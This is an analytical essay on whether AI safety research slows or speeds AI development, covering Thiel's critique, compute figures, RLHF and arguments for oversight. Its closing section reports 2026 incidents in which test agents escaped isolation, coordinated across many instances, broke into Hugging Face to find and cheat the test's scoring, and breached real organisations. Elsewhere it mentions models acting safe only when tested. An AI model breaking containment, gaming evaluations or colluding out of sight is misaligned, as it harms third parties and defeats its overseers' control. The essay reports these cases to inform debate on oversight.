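Thiel wrote two essays with Sam Wolfe for First Things, and the first is more relevant to the argument. *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025) gives the history behind the third premise. Thiel and Wolfe argue that the atomic bomb ended the old faith in science, and that the world then looked for a way to end science. They cite a 1946 film, *One World or None*, which presented global control of atomic energy as a matter of life and death. *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) is about Pope Benedict XVI's beliefs about the end of the world, and it mentions AI once, in a list of things that young people fear.

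### Testing the premises

**Growth and conflict.** There is some evidence that prosperity makes politics gentler. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that Americans became more tolerant when living standards were rising and less so when they stalled. He had to make an exception for the 1930s, when the country's worst slump led to the New Deal. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 per cent after financial crises. Ordinary recessions did not have this effect, so a sudden crash seems to matter more than slow growth. Japan, for example, has grown by less than 1 per cent a year on average since the early 1990s and remains a peaceful democracy.

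Thiel himself gives a counterexample. He told the Hoover Institution's viewers that trade does not guarantee peace, and cited *The Great Illusion*, a 1910 bestseller. *The Great Illusion* argued that a European war would ruin everyone who took part. The war came four years later, after decades of rapid growth. Growth probably helps, but it is neither necessary for a free society nor enough to prevent conflict. The premise is also about zero growth, whereas productivity growth in rich countries has slowed but not stopped.

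Thiel presented AI as the last source of growth when he told Douthat that without it there was "just nothing going on". That is too strong, since solar panels, reusable rockets and vaccines have all made large advances in the past fifteen years. A more serious problem for his argument is that he rates AI modestly himself, putting it on a par with the early internet. In the Hoover Institution interview he dismissed talk of a godlike intelligence as "transhumanist nonsense". He also suspects that a lack of intelligence is not what holds progress back, because society already has many clever people and makes poor use of them.

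If Thiel is right, restricting AI would have an economic cost but would hardly end growth. If AI adds a percentage point a year to growth for a decade or so, as he thinks the internet did, a five-year pause would leave output at most about 5 per cent lower than it would have been, and the gap would close once the delayed boost had run its course. That is a lot of money, but losing it would not turn a democracy into a zero-sum tyranny. If AI could instead double or triple the rate of growth, a pause would cost far more, but it would also be harder to dismiss fears about such a powerful technology. Thiel's argument requires AI to be so powerful that losing it would be a disaster, but not so powerful that building it would be one.

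He could reply that even a modest source of growth is precious when there are no others. Or he could base his argument on the fear alone. Voters might accept a surveillance state to protect them from AI even if AI turned out to be harmless, much as people can give up liberties over an exaggerated threat of terrorism. The second reply is stronger, but it requires him to drop the claim about stagnation, which leaves only a warning about government power.

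**Fear and global control.** WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account, says that people who fear the risks of freedom will trade it for safety. Some proposals would indeed restrict freedom heavily for the sake of safety. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should agree to shut down large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

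But the history that Thiel and Wolfe tell is mostly about a world government that never came. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own dangerous atomic facilities and inspect the rest. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries built thousands of warheads. Fear of nuclear war did eventually lead to a treaty against the spread of the weapons and an inspection agency with a narrow mandate, but governments stayed sovereign. If fear of nuclear war led to no more than that, fear of AI may not bring the world much closer to a single government.

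Thiel also makes a subtler version of the argument, that national regulators come to govern the world because everyone defers to them. He told Douthat that the American drug and nuclear agencies already do this, and that nobody could design a small modular reactor and just build it in Argentina. Argentina did begin building one, called CAREM, in 2014 under its own regulator, but later stopped for lack of money.

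He also argues that nobody could enforce a ban on dangerous AI without monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". This exaggerates what enforcement would need at present, because the most capable models require huge data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors can find these more easily than they can monitor everyone's typing. If cheaper methods let small groups train dangerous systems, inspectors would have to watch far more people, and his worry would be more realistic.

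The strongest premise is that global control would lead to stagnation and tyranny. A world government would have no rival, and nobody could leave. Thiel compares it to East Germany with no escape, and wonders how high taxes would go if people could not move. There is some historical support for the premise. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe grew rich partly because no empire reunited it after Rome fell, so inventors and dissenters turned away by one ruler could try another. Columbus, for example, failed to persuade the king of Portugal and then got his ships from Spain.

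Scheidel's argument applies to an empire that controls everything, but most proposals for AI would control one activity. Every country agreed under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers switched to other chemicals, with little loss of freedom for anyone. AI would be harder to contain in this way because it is useful in so many fields, but the step from one treaty to a world state still needs an argument. Thiel and Wolfe illustrate that step mainly with fiction, taking their example of a world government that suppresses technology from the Japanese comic *One Piece*.

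Even if all four premises are granted, Thiel must show that the danger of tyranny exceeds the danger of AI. He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry more about the Antichrist because nobody is worried about it. Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it is weak evidence of how large the danger is. His conclusion also applies only to people who seek worldwide limits. A researcher who finds out how to stop a model from helping with weapons has not asked for a global authority, and may make one less necessary. In First Things, Thiel and Wolfe answer "Neither" to the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon and hope for an unspecified third way, for which safety research that works would be a reasonable candidate.

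### The published replies

Some of the first replies came from the community that Thiel was criticising. In the forum thread *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, one commenter noted that Thiel had offered no argument against the risk itself and had badly misquoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his paper on a "vulnerable world", Bostrom considers what would be needed if some invention made mass destruction easy. Thiel tends to present this conditional answer as a political programme.

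Not everyone on the thread disagreed with Thiel. One participant said that the arguments for doom all took the form "what if?", and that people should go back to ordinary engineering, building things and dealing with side effects as they appear. Another replied that the same argument would justify making viruses more dangerous in the laboratory. The first participant accepted caution there because those experiments were already dangerous, but said that the AI of early 2023 was not. Their disagreement depended on whether there will be time to react once AI is dangerous, a question Thiel's speech did not address.

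Other critics pointed to Thiel's financial interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observed that the portrait of the Antichrist fits everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments. (He attributes an attack on AI safety researchers to the 2026 essay, but it comes from the lectures.) One of Thiel's investments is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and their security services. In 2025, Douthat had suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist who wanted to control the world might well use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel answered that he did not think this was what he was doing.

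A person's interests do not make his argument false, and safety researchers have interests too, since their careers depend on AI being dangerous. Lichtenberg's more damaging objection is that calling people who want to regulate AI servants of the Antichrist makes it impossible to discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is a good one. Thiel's secular argument does not need the label, and the label makes it harder to separate sensible restrictions from the ones he fears.

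The religious version also has theological problems. Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, says it is untrue that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist, and Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says that Thiel misunderstands the pope he relies on. The verse about "peace and safety" also fits his argument poorly. Paul writes that sudden destruction will come upon people while they are saying those words, so the speakers think all is well. This describes someone who dismisses the dangers of AI better than it describes Yudkowsky.

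### Three claims in one charge

Thiel is the best-known of these critics, but others have reached similar conclusions without his theology. When they say that safety work replaces building, they may mean that it diverts talent, obstructs projects, or weakens the will to build. A critic can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others.

The most literal version of the charge is that safety work draws talented people away from building. Thiel implies this in his Oxford story about clever people who once wanted to build AI and ended up trying to stop it. Proving it would require showing how many people work on safety and what they would otherwise have done. Safety work takes a mathematician away from building, in the critic's sense, if she would otherwise have gone into AI capabilities, but not if she would have taught logic.

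The claim about obstruction concerns laws, licences and delays. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, made it most prominently at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety, and Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that established companies often ask for safety rules that suit themselves. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He added that not all concerns about safety should be dropped. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

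Vance has close ties to Thiel. The National Catholic Reporter notes that he used to work for an investment firm Thiel cofounded, and that Thiel gave $15 million to a group supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. But in his Paris speech, Vance made an ordinary argument about industry and competition that doesn't depend on the idea of an Antichrist.

Vance was warning about future rules more than describing existing ones, and his argument was weak because it had few examples to support it. In some of the clearest cases before his speech, regulation delayed AI products for reasons that had little to do with AI safety research. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over privacy, and in 2024 Apple withheld new AI features from European customers because of competition rules. California's legislature did pass a bill in 2024 that would have required developers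 of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in *Palladium* in January 2025, Ben Landau-Taylor counts the "doomers" among several factions that want to cripple AI through regulation, but he also argues that they helped create the industry they fear. He says they inspired the founders of OpenAI and other companies by telling everyone that superintelligent machines were possible and would be supremely powerful, and that they are now telling governments the same thing. A government that believes them may well decide to build such a machine before its rivals do. On this account, safety advocates failed to slow AI down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their work has replaced building.

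The claim about will is broader and harder to test. In their 2023 essay *Against Safetyism*, Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, who write about finance and technology, see fear of AI as the latest case of an aversion to risk that had already held back nuclear power. They regard the aversion itself as a danger. Their book *Boom* (2024) explains how optimism might cause progress. Big projects need many people to invest at once, each trusting that the others will deliver. Chipmakers built faster chips because they expected software that would use them, and programmers wrote the software because they expected the chips. Shared enthusiasm, even a financial bubble, can get everyone to start together. Widespread fear could stop them from starting, even if no law forbade the work and no engineers left.

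In his 2020 essay *It's Time to Build*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, blamed America's failure to build on a lack of desire. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 was much more hostile. It says that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology for six decades, under names that include existential risk, the precautionary principle, tech ethics, and trust and safety. Trust and safety is the usual name for the departments that remove fraud and abuse from websites. Because the list groups their work with concerns about human extinction, it does not help a reader decide which kinds of caution are worth having. The manifesto also claims that slowing AI costs lives, and it says its enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. It does not examine whether any particular warning about AI is correct.

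Andreessen's manifesto names among its patron saints two anonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and whose name mocks effective altruism. *Forbes* later identified one of them, "Beff Jezos", as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement bases its argument on a proposal by some physicists that matter driven by a source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and use up more of it. Effective accelerationists see life, markets and AI as steps in this process, and conclude that people should speed it up. The conclusion does not follow, because the fact that a natural process uses up energy, as a forest fire does, is not a reason to speed it up.

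Effective accelerationists and Thiel agree that centralised control is a great danger, but they differ on how much human survival matters. The accelerationists' founding statement says that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. When Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes.

AI itself is the hardest case for the claim that fear weakens the will to build. Public alarm rose sharply in 2023, when an open letter called for a moratorium and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic later signed a statement about extinction. Investment in AI still grew enormously over the next two years. Some of those executives may even have found the warnings useful, since describing AI as powerful enough to end the world could make it more attractive to investors. Nuclear power,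 which talented students learned to avoid, fits the claim much better. Fear seems to weaken the will to build when a technology is already losing money or public support, whereas AI has so far offered the prospect of very large profits.

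## Whether safety research slows or speeds AI development

Investors kept funding AI after the warnings of 2023, so public fear has not cut off the field's money. Safety research might still slow AI development by taking engineers and computers that companies would otherwise use to make their models more capable, or it might speed development up. Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one leaves less room or less need for the other, and complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable.

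Safety research can both slow and speed AI development. It slows development by using people and computing power that could have gone to other work, and by setting conditions that a model must meet before a company trains or releases it. It speeds development by producing methods that make AI products usable. Similarly, an anaesthetist's salary could have paid for a second surgeon, and she can postpone an operation until the patient is fit for it, but her skill makes possible long operations that nobody could bear awake.

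### People, money and computing power

Few people work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people did technical safety research full-time and about 500 more worked on governance and other non-technical questions. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers worldwide, in all subjects, in 2018. If everyone in McAleese's count had gone into building technology instead, they would have added about one person for every 8,000 of those researchers.

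Safety is also a small share of AI research under broader definitions. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which counts work on reliability and fairness as well as on catastrophe, found that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022, although the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled. Philanthropists gave a little over $100 million to AI safety in 2024, by most estimates. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI that year at $252 billion, about two thousand times as much. The philanthropic figure excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which is probably more than philanthropists give.

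Inside the companies, computing power is a better measure than money, because safety and capability researchers want the same chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures on this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true share is somewhat higher. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company also cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

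If a company uses 6 per cent of its computing power for safety research, moving all of that to capabilities would raise the computing power available there from 94 units to 100, a gain of 6.4 per cent. OpenAI says that its computing power about tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and a company growing at that rate gains 6.4 per cent in about three weeks. By this rough calculation, abolishing safety research would put the company about three weeks ahead, and the lead would not grow from year to year unless the safety share did.

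Running safeguards takes more resources than studying them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks what its models do while they work, adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If the monitoring covered all of OpenAI's work, the same machines would do five-sixths as much, and on the same assumption about growth the company would be about two months behind.

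AI companies have sometimes put capabilities ahead of safety research when allocating computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's leaders turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that the team could not pursue its more ambitious ideas as a result. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

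The clearest case of substitution came from Anthropic in late 2026. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them efficiently. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 others were due to follow, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It is usually unclear what safety researchers would otherwise have done, but these people had been building more capable AI until they moved. A critic could fairly add that a few exceptional engineers matter more than the number of people moved. But the transfer happened at one company during a boom, so it cannot help explain a slowdown that began in the 1970s.

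### How an alignment method became a product

The best example of safety research speeding up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. This works well for games, where the score defines success, but nobody can write a formula for a polite answer or a graceful movement. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed learning the reward from people's judgements, which they saw as a step towards alignment.

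One of their tasks was to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The method had four steps:

1. The robot moves about, at first almost at random, and the software records short clips.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts those choices. If clips A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 per cent.
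4. The robot trains to earn high scores from the reward model, while the person keeps comparing new clips to correct the model's mistakes.

The robot learned to flip after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Researchers then applied the method to language. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people and learn from their feedback. No such model existed, so he and other safety researchers helped train larger and larger ones, up to GPT-2 in 2019, which had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The alignment project therefore contributed to capabilities even before the feedback began.

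GPT-3, its much larger successor, was trained to continue text, so it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem with InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which they then used to train the language model. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the full-sized model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way, and its competitors adopted the method too.

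RLHF made language models much more useful without adding much to what they knew. How much it sped up the whole field is less certain, because companies badly wanted models that followed instructions and might have found another way to build them. People preferred a model trained only on example answers written by contractors to GPT-3, though they liked the RLHF model more. Christiano argued in 2023 that RLHF had only a modest effect on the pace of AI, and that avoiding it would have hidden what the models could do and led to a more sudden jump later. He was defending his own work, but the result from training on example answers supports his claim that the effect was modest. RLHF probably made good chatbots arrive sooner, but they would probably have arrived without it.

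Safety research can also speed AI up by helping a careful company compete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that other companies can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them, and that they copy responsible practices when job candidates start choosing employers on that basis. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If thezvi is right, safety work could speed AI up, whereas Thiel fears it will slow AI down, and the effect could be much larger than safety's share of computing power suggests.

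### Telling safety progress from capability

Much of what is counted as safety work, such as RLHF, may be capability research under another name. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tested this by checking whether generally more capable models also score better on standard safety benchmarks.

The researchers collected the results of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

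Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and several measures of social bias showed little relation to capability. More capable models were clearly more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Results for calibration depended on the measure used. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One common measure of calibration also rewards accuracy, and it rose almost in step with capability. Another, which isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, hardly rose with capability.

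Ren and colleagues concluded that a developer could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called safetywashing, and that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models grow. Their result weakens the claim that safety work diverts effort from building AI. A team that raises a TruthfulQA score may be doing much the same work as a capabilities team, so counting it as safety work overstates the diversion. A team that makes models harder to jailbreak, however, does use engineers for something that larger models would not deliver anyway.

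The study's correlations across finished models cannot show what caused the scores, and the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something important. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicines is safer, whether safety or capabilities researchers produced the improvement.

### When AI does the safety research

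AI may soon do much of the safety research itself, which would divert fewer people from building AI. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97 per cent of the task's performance gap, whereas two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

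The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, though, while two people would work about 80 in an ordinary week. The comparison is therefore better evidence about cost than about skill. The agents used about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22 an hour, which is far less than a researcher earns. The task also had a numerical score, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked. Many alignment problems have no such score, and the hardest of these is telling whether a model only appears to be safe.

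Automating research helps capabilities as well as safety. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. According to Soni, safety took about 12 per cent of the computing power for research carried out by AI, twice its share of AI research as a whole. Automation has apparently favoured safety a little at Anthropic so far, but nearly nine-tenths of the automated effort still goes to other work. Soni's figures cover a single week at one company, which is thin evidence for a trend. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose that companies and others track this directly.

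### Conditions for training and release

Safety research can also slow AI by giving a company reasons to wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. Researchers keep a new model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. When employees start to use the model, the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. A public release needs further protection against misuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explicitly ties the pace of development to such safeguards. Anthropic put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, though UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued and would recover some of the lost time.

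A six-week delay is twice as long as the three weeks Anthropic seems to lose to all its safety computing. But it matters whether the research caused the delay or shortened it. Suppose a company will release an agent only if its monitor catches 99 of every 100 attempts at sabotage, and the monitor now catches 90. Without research, the company must wait indefinitely or give up its rule. If researchers get the monitor to 99 within three months, they have brought the release forward.

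Research can also create the condition that delays a release. If the researchers discover that the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, the company may demand new tests for a model it was about to release. As with the invented reactor, whether that delay counts as a loss depends on what would have happened without the research.

### A Climb to Armageddon

People who claim that safety research helps AI advance usually mean it as a defence of the research. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use the same claim in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* to argue that safety research may be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so the fall might kill her instead of breaking a bone, and it would be kinder to refuse.

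They apply the same reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we do not.
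4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues treat this more as a puzzle than a recommendation, and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

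The third premise, that safety work makes AI more powerful when it first fails, depends on how that work affects development. AI's power at that point depends on how fast it grows and how long it runs before failing. If safety work slows growth by 6 per cent but doubles the time to failure, AI will be almost twice as powerful when it fails. RLHF, for example, helped companies to sell much more capable systems. But the premise does not hold for a halt, which stops growth. A forum reader of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's abstract objected that they had overlooked pausing, which many of the most worried people want. The philosophers themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Accelerationists therefore cannot use the argument to defend building without safeguards, since it supports leaving AI unsafe only so that it fails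 while it is still weak.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One is optimism, which rejects the first premise and holds that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and machines. They add that safety becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the board, whereas causing damage takes no precision. They also argue that if AI's power to protect only kept pace with its power to harm, a brief imbalance would eventually bring disaster, and a later disaster would be worse.

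These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 10 per cent every year, the chance of going fifty years without one is about 1 in 200. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each year, however, the chance of never failing is about 81 per cent. A system can also be more reliable than its parts. Two independent checks that each miss one fault in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand, although two AI monitors trained on similar data may well miss the same faults.

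The argument is much weaker if failure is uncertain. If safety work halves the chance that AI ever fails but makes any failure 50% worse, the expected harm still falls by a quarter. Optimists need only show that safety work, even if imperfect, reduces the chance of failure by a larger factor than it increases the harm a failure would do.

**Holism.** Others accept that safety work makes the first failure worse but also consider what happens afterwards. Suppose AI gains one unit of power a year, a failure kills 10,000 people per unit of power, and the yearly chance of a failure is one in two without safety work and one in four with it. Safety work then delays the first failure from two years to four on average, and raises its expected toll from 20,000 deaths to 40,000. But if development continues after each failure, safety work halves the expected toll over ten years, from 275,000 deaths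 to 137,500.

The argument therefore works only if an early failure changes what people do next. Cappelen and colleagues reply that what is true of one climb is true of every climb. But AI developers keep their models and knowledge after an accident, so they don't start each new climb from the ground. Cappelen and colleagues also think it somewhat naive to expect even a severe failure to end all climbing, and a milder one would be even less likely to do so. They could answer that small disasters at least make people careful. OpenAI did pause parts of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but that incident killed nobody, and companies can learn from accidents of that size without deliberately leaving their systems unsafe.

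Another holist reply is that AI's benefits before a catastrophe might outweigh the catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a gamble, because a powerful AI could produce new horrors as easily as new cures. They are right that the reply is weak if the catastrophe is human extinction. A third version supposes that the worst will happen whatever we do, so we may as well prevent smaller disasters before then. Cappelen and colleagues grant much of this, but warn that AI which seems safe attracts investment and could bring the catastrophe sooner. Holism is the strongest of the replies when failures are survivable, but it offers little when we wouldn't survive the first one.

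The remaining reply is mitigation, which accepts that AI will fail and tries to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these measures also depend on fallible people, and that undoing harm is harder than causing it. They add that mitigation may delay failures, or make their timing more variable, so that some happen when AI is much more powerful. They offer no evidence that actual mitigation measures have this effect. Offline backups and vaccine stockpiles would limit many AI disasters, and it is hard to see why they would make AI more powerful. Such measures would do little against a system that had taken control and was working to defeat them.

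The philosophers concede that ordinary mitigation can be valuable, and that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent falls and soften them. With handles, the climber may go higher and still come to less harm. This concession limits their conclusion to safety work that resembles chalk, meaning work that lets companies use stronger systems without reducing the damage when one fails. The conclusion might therefore apply to a method that makes a chatbot more obliging, but not to one for shutting down a runaway agent.

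## The reply that development without oversight risks catastrophe

Safety research obliges nobody to use its results, so people who think AI could cause a catastrophe usually want oversight as well. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems are becoming able to do grave harm.
2. Their developers cannot yet reliably control them or predict what they will do.
3. Some of the harm could not be undone.
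4. Developers would not bear its full cost, so they accept larger risks than the public would.
5. Therefore someone outside the companies should be able to inspect their work, test it and if necessary stop it.

### The objections to each step

The obvious objection to the claim about grave harm is that AI cannot physically hunt people and depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make this point in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a reply to the 2023 statement on extinction. But they accept that misuse of AI could cause massive death, and that a flawed system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions without being especially clever. They object to talk of extinction, and a government does not need to believe AI could cause extinction to want checks on something that might kill a million people.

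Expert opinion supports the claim, though less strongly than it first appears. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer, see the group's answers, and answer again. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continued. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Those are very different events, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage but killed fewer than 2,000 people. The experts thought practical countermeasures would help, but still put the chance above 10 per cent for five kinds of risk, including weapons and cyberattacks.

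Critics of the claim about control say that engineers will fix AI's faults as they appear, as they do with other products. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs this argument from a podcast interview with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. In his view, if hostile AI systems try to manipulate people, those people will have AI assistants that work like spam filters.

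The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the same podcast that permanent control of a superintelligent machine is impossible. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, and nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs. This standard is too strict, because most bugs are harmless and society accepts bridges and aircraft that nobody can guarantee forever. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand each year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 90 per cent. LeCun's argument also has a gap, because it holds only if defenders always have time to respond. The behaviour of AI agents in 2026, described below, gives some reason to doubt that they will.

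Richards and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt a sudden extinction. A machine could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without them. Robotics lags far behind software, so the change would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. But that would require somebody to be watching and to have the authority to act, which is what advocates of oversight are asking for. Some irreversible harms also don't require an automated economy. Nobody could recall an engineered virus once it had spread, or a dangerous model once thousands of people had copied it.

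Defenders of the companies can answer the claim about costs by saying that developers already face lawsuits, lost customers and rising insurance premiums. These deterrents work well for ordinary accidents but badly for very large ones. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs the world $20 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $200 billion, four times the profit. But the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion and it still expects to profit from releasing early.

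Competition makes this worse, since a company that waits may lose its lead to a less careful one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate this excuse and could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A company could stop, but its rivals would still be free to continue. Countries face the same pressure. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of American national security professionals, found that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global AI leadership. One might expect such people to put the race first, but the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, supported the survey.

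Even if all this is right, governments would not necessarily do better. Officials know less about the models than the people who build them do, and a poorly designed rule can delay safety measures as easily as it delays dangerous development. The argument therefore supports only oversight that is better than none, and it leaves open whether that means audits, licences or the laws that some governments have already passed. The most serious form of this objection is that a government with enough power to prevent catastrophe could also become a tyranny.

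### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two outside groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that the groups found about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

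Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible four days later, on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. This delay is good evidence that a developer's supervision of its own systems can fail. The investigation was useful, but METR and Redwood took part because OpenAI asked them to, and a more secretive company could have kept them out.

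Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, with some of the break-ins happening as early as April. The Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. The people who set up the tests were partly at fault. An outside inspector might have found their mistake sooner, and the public might have learned of the breaches before the end of July if Anthropic had been required to report them promptly. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, and the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models.

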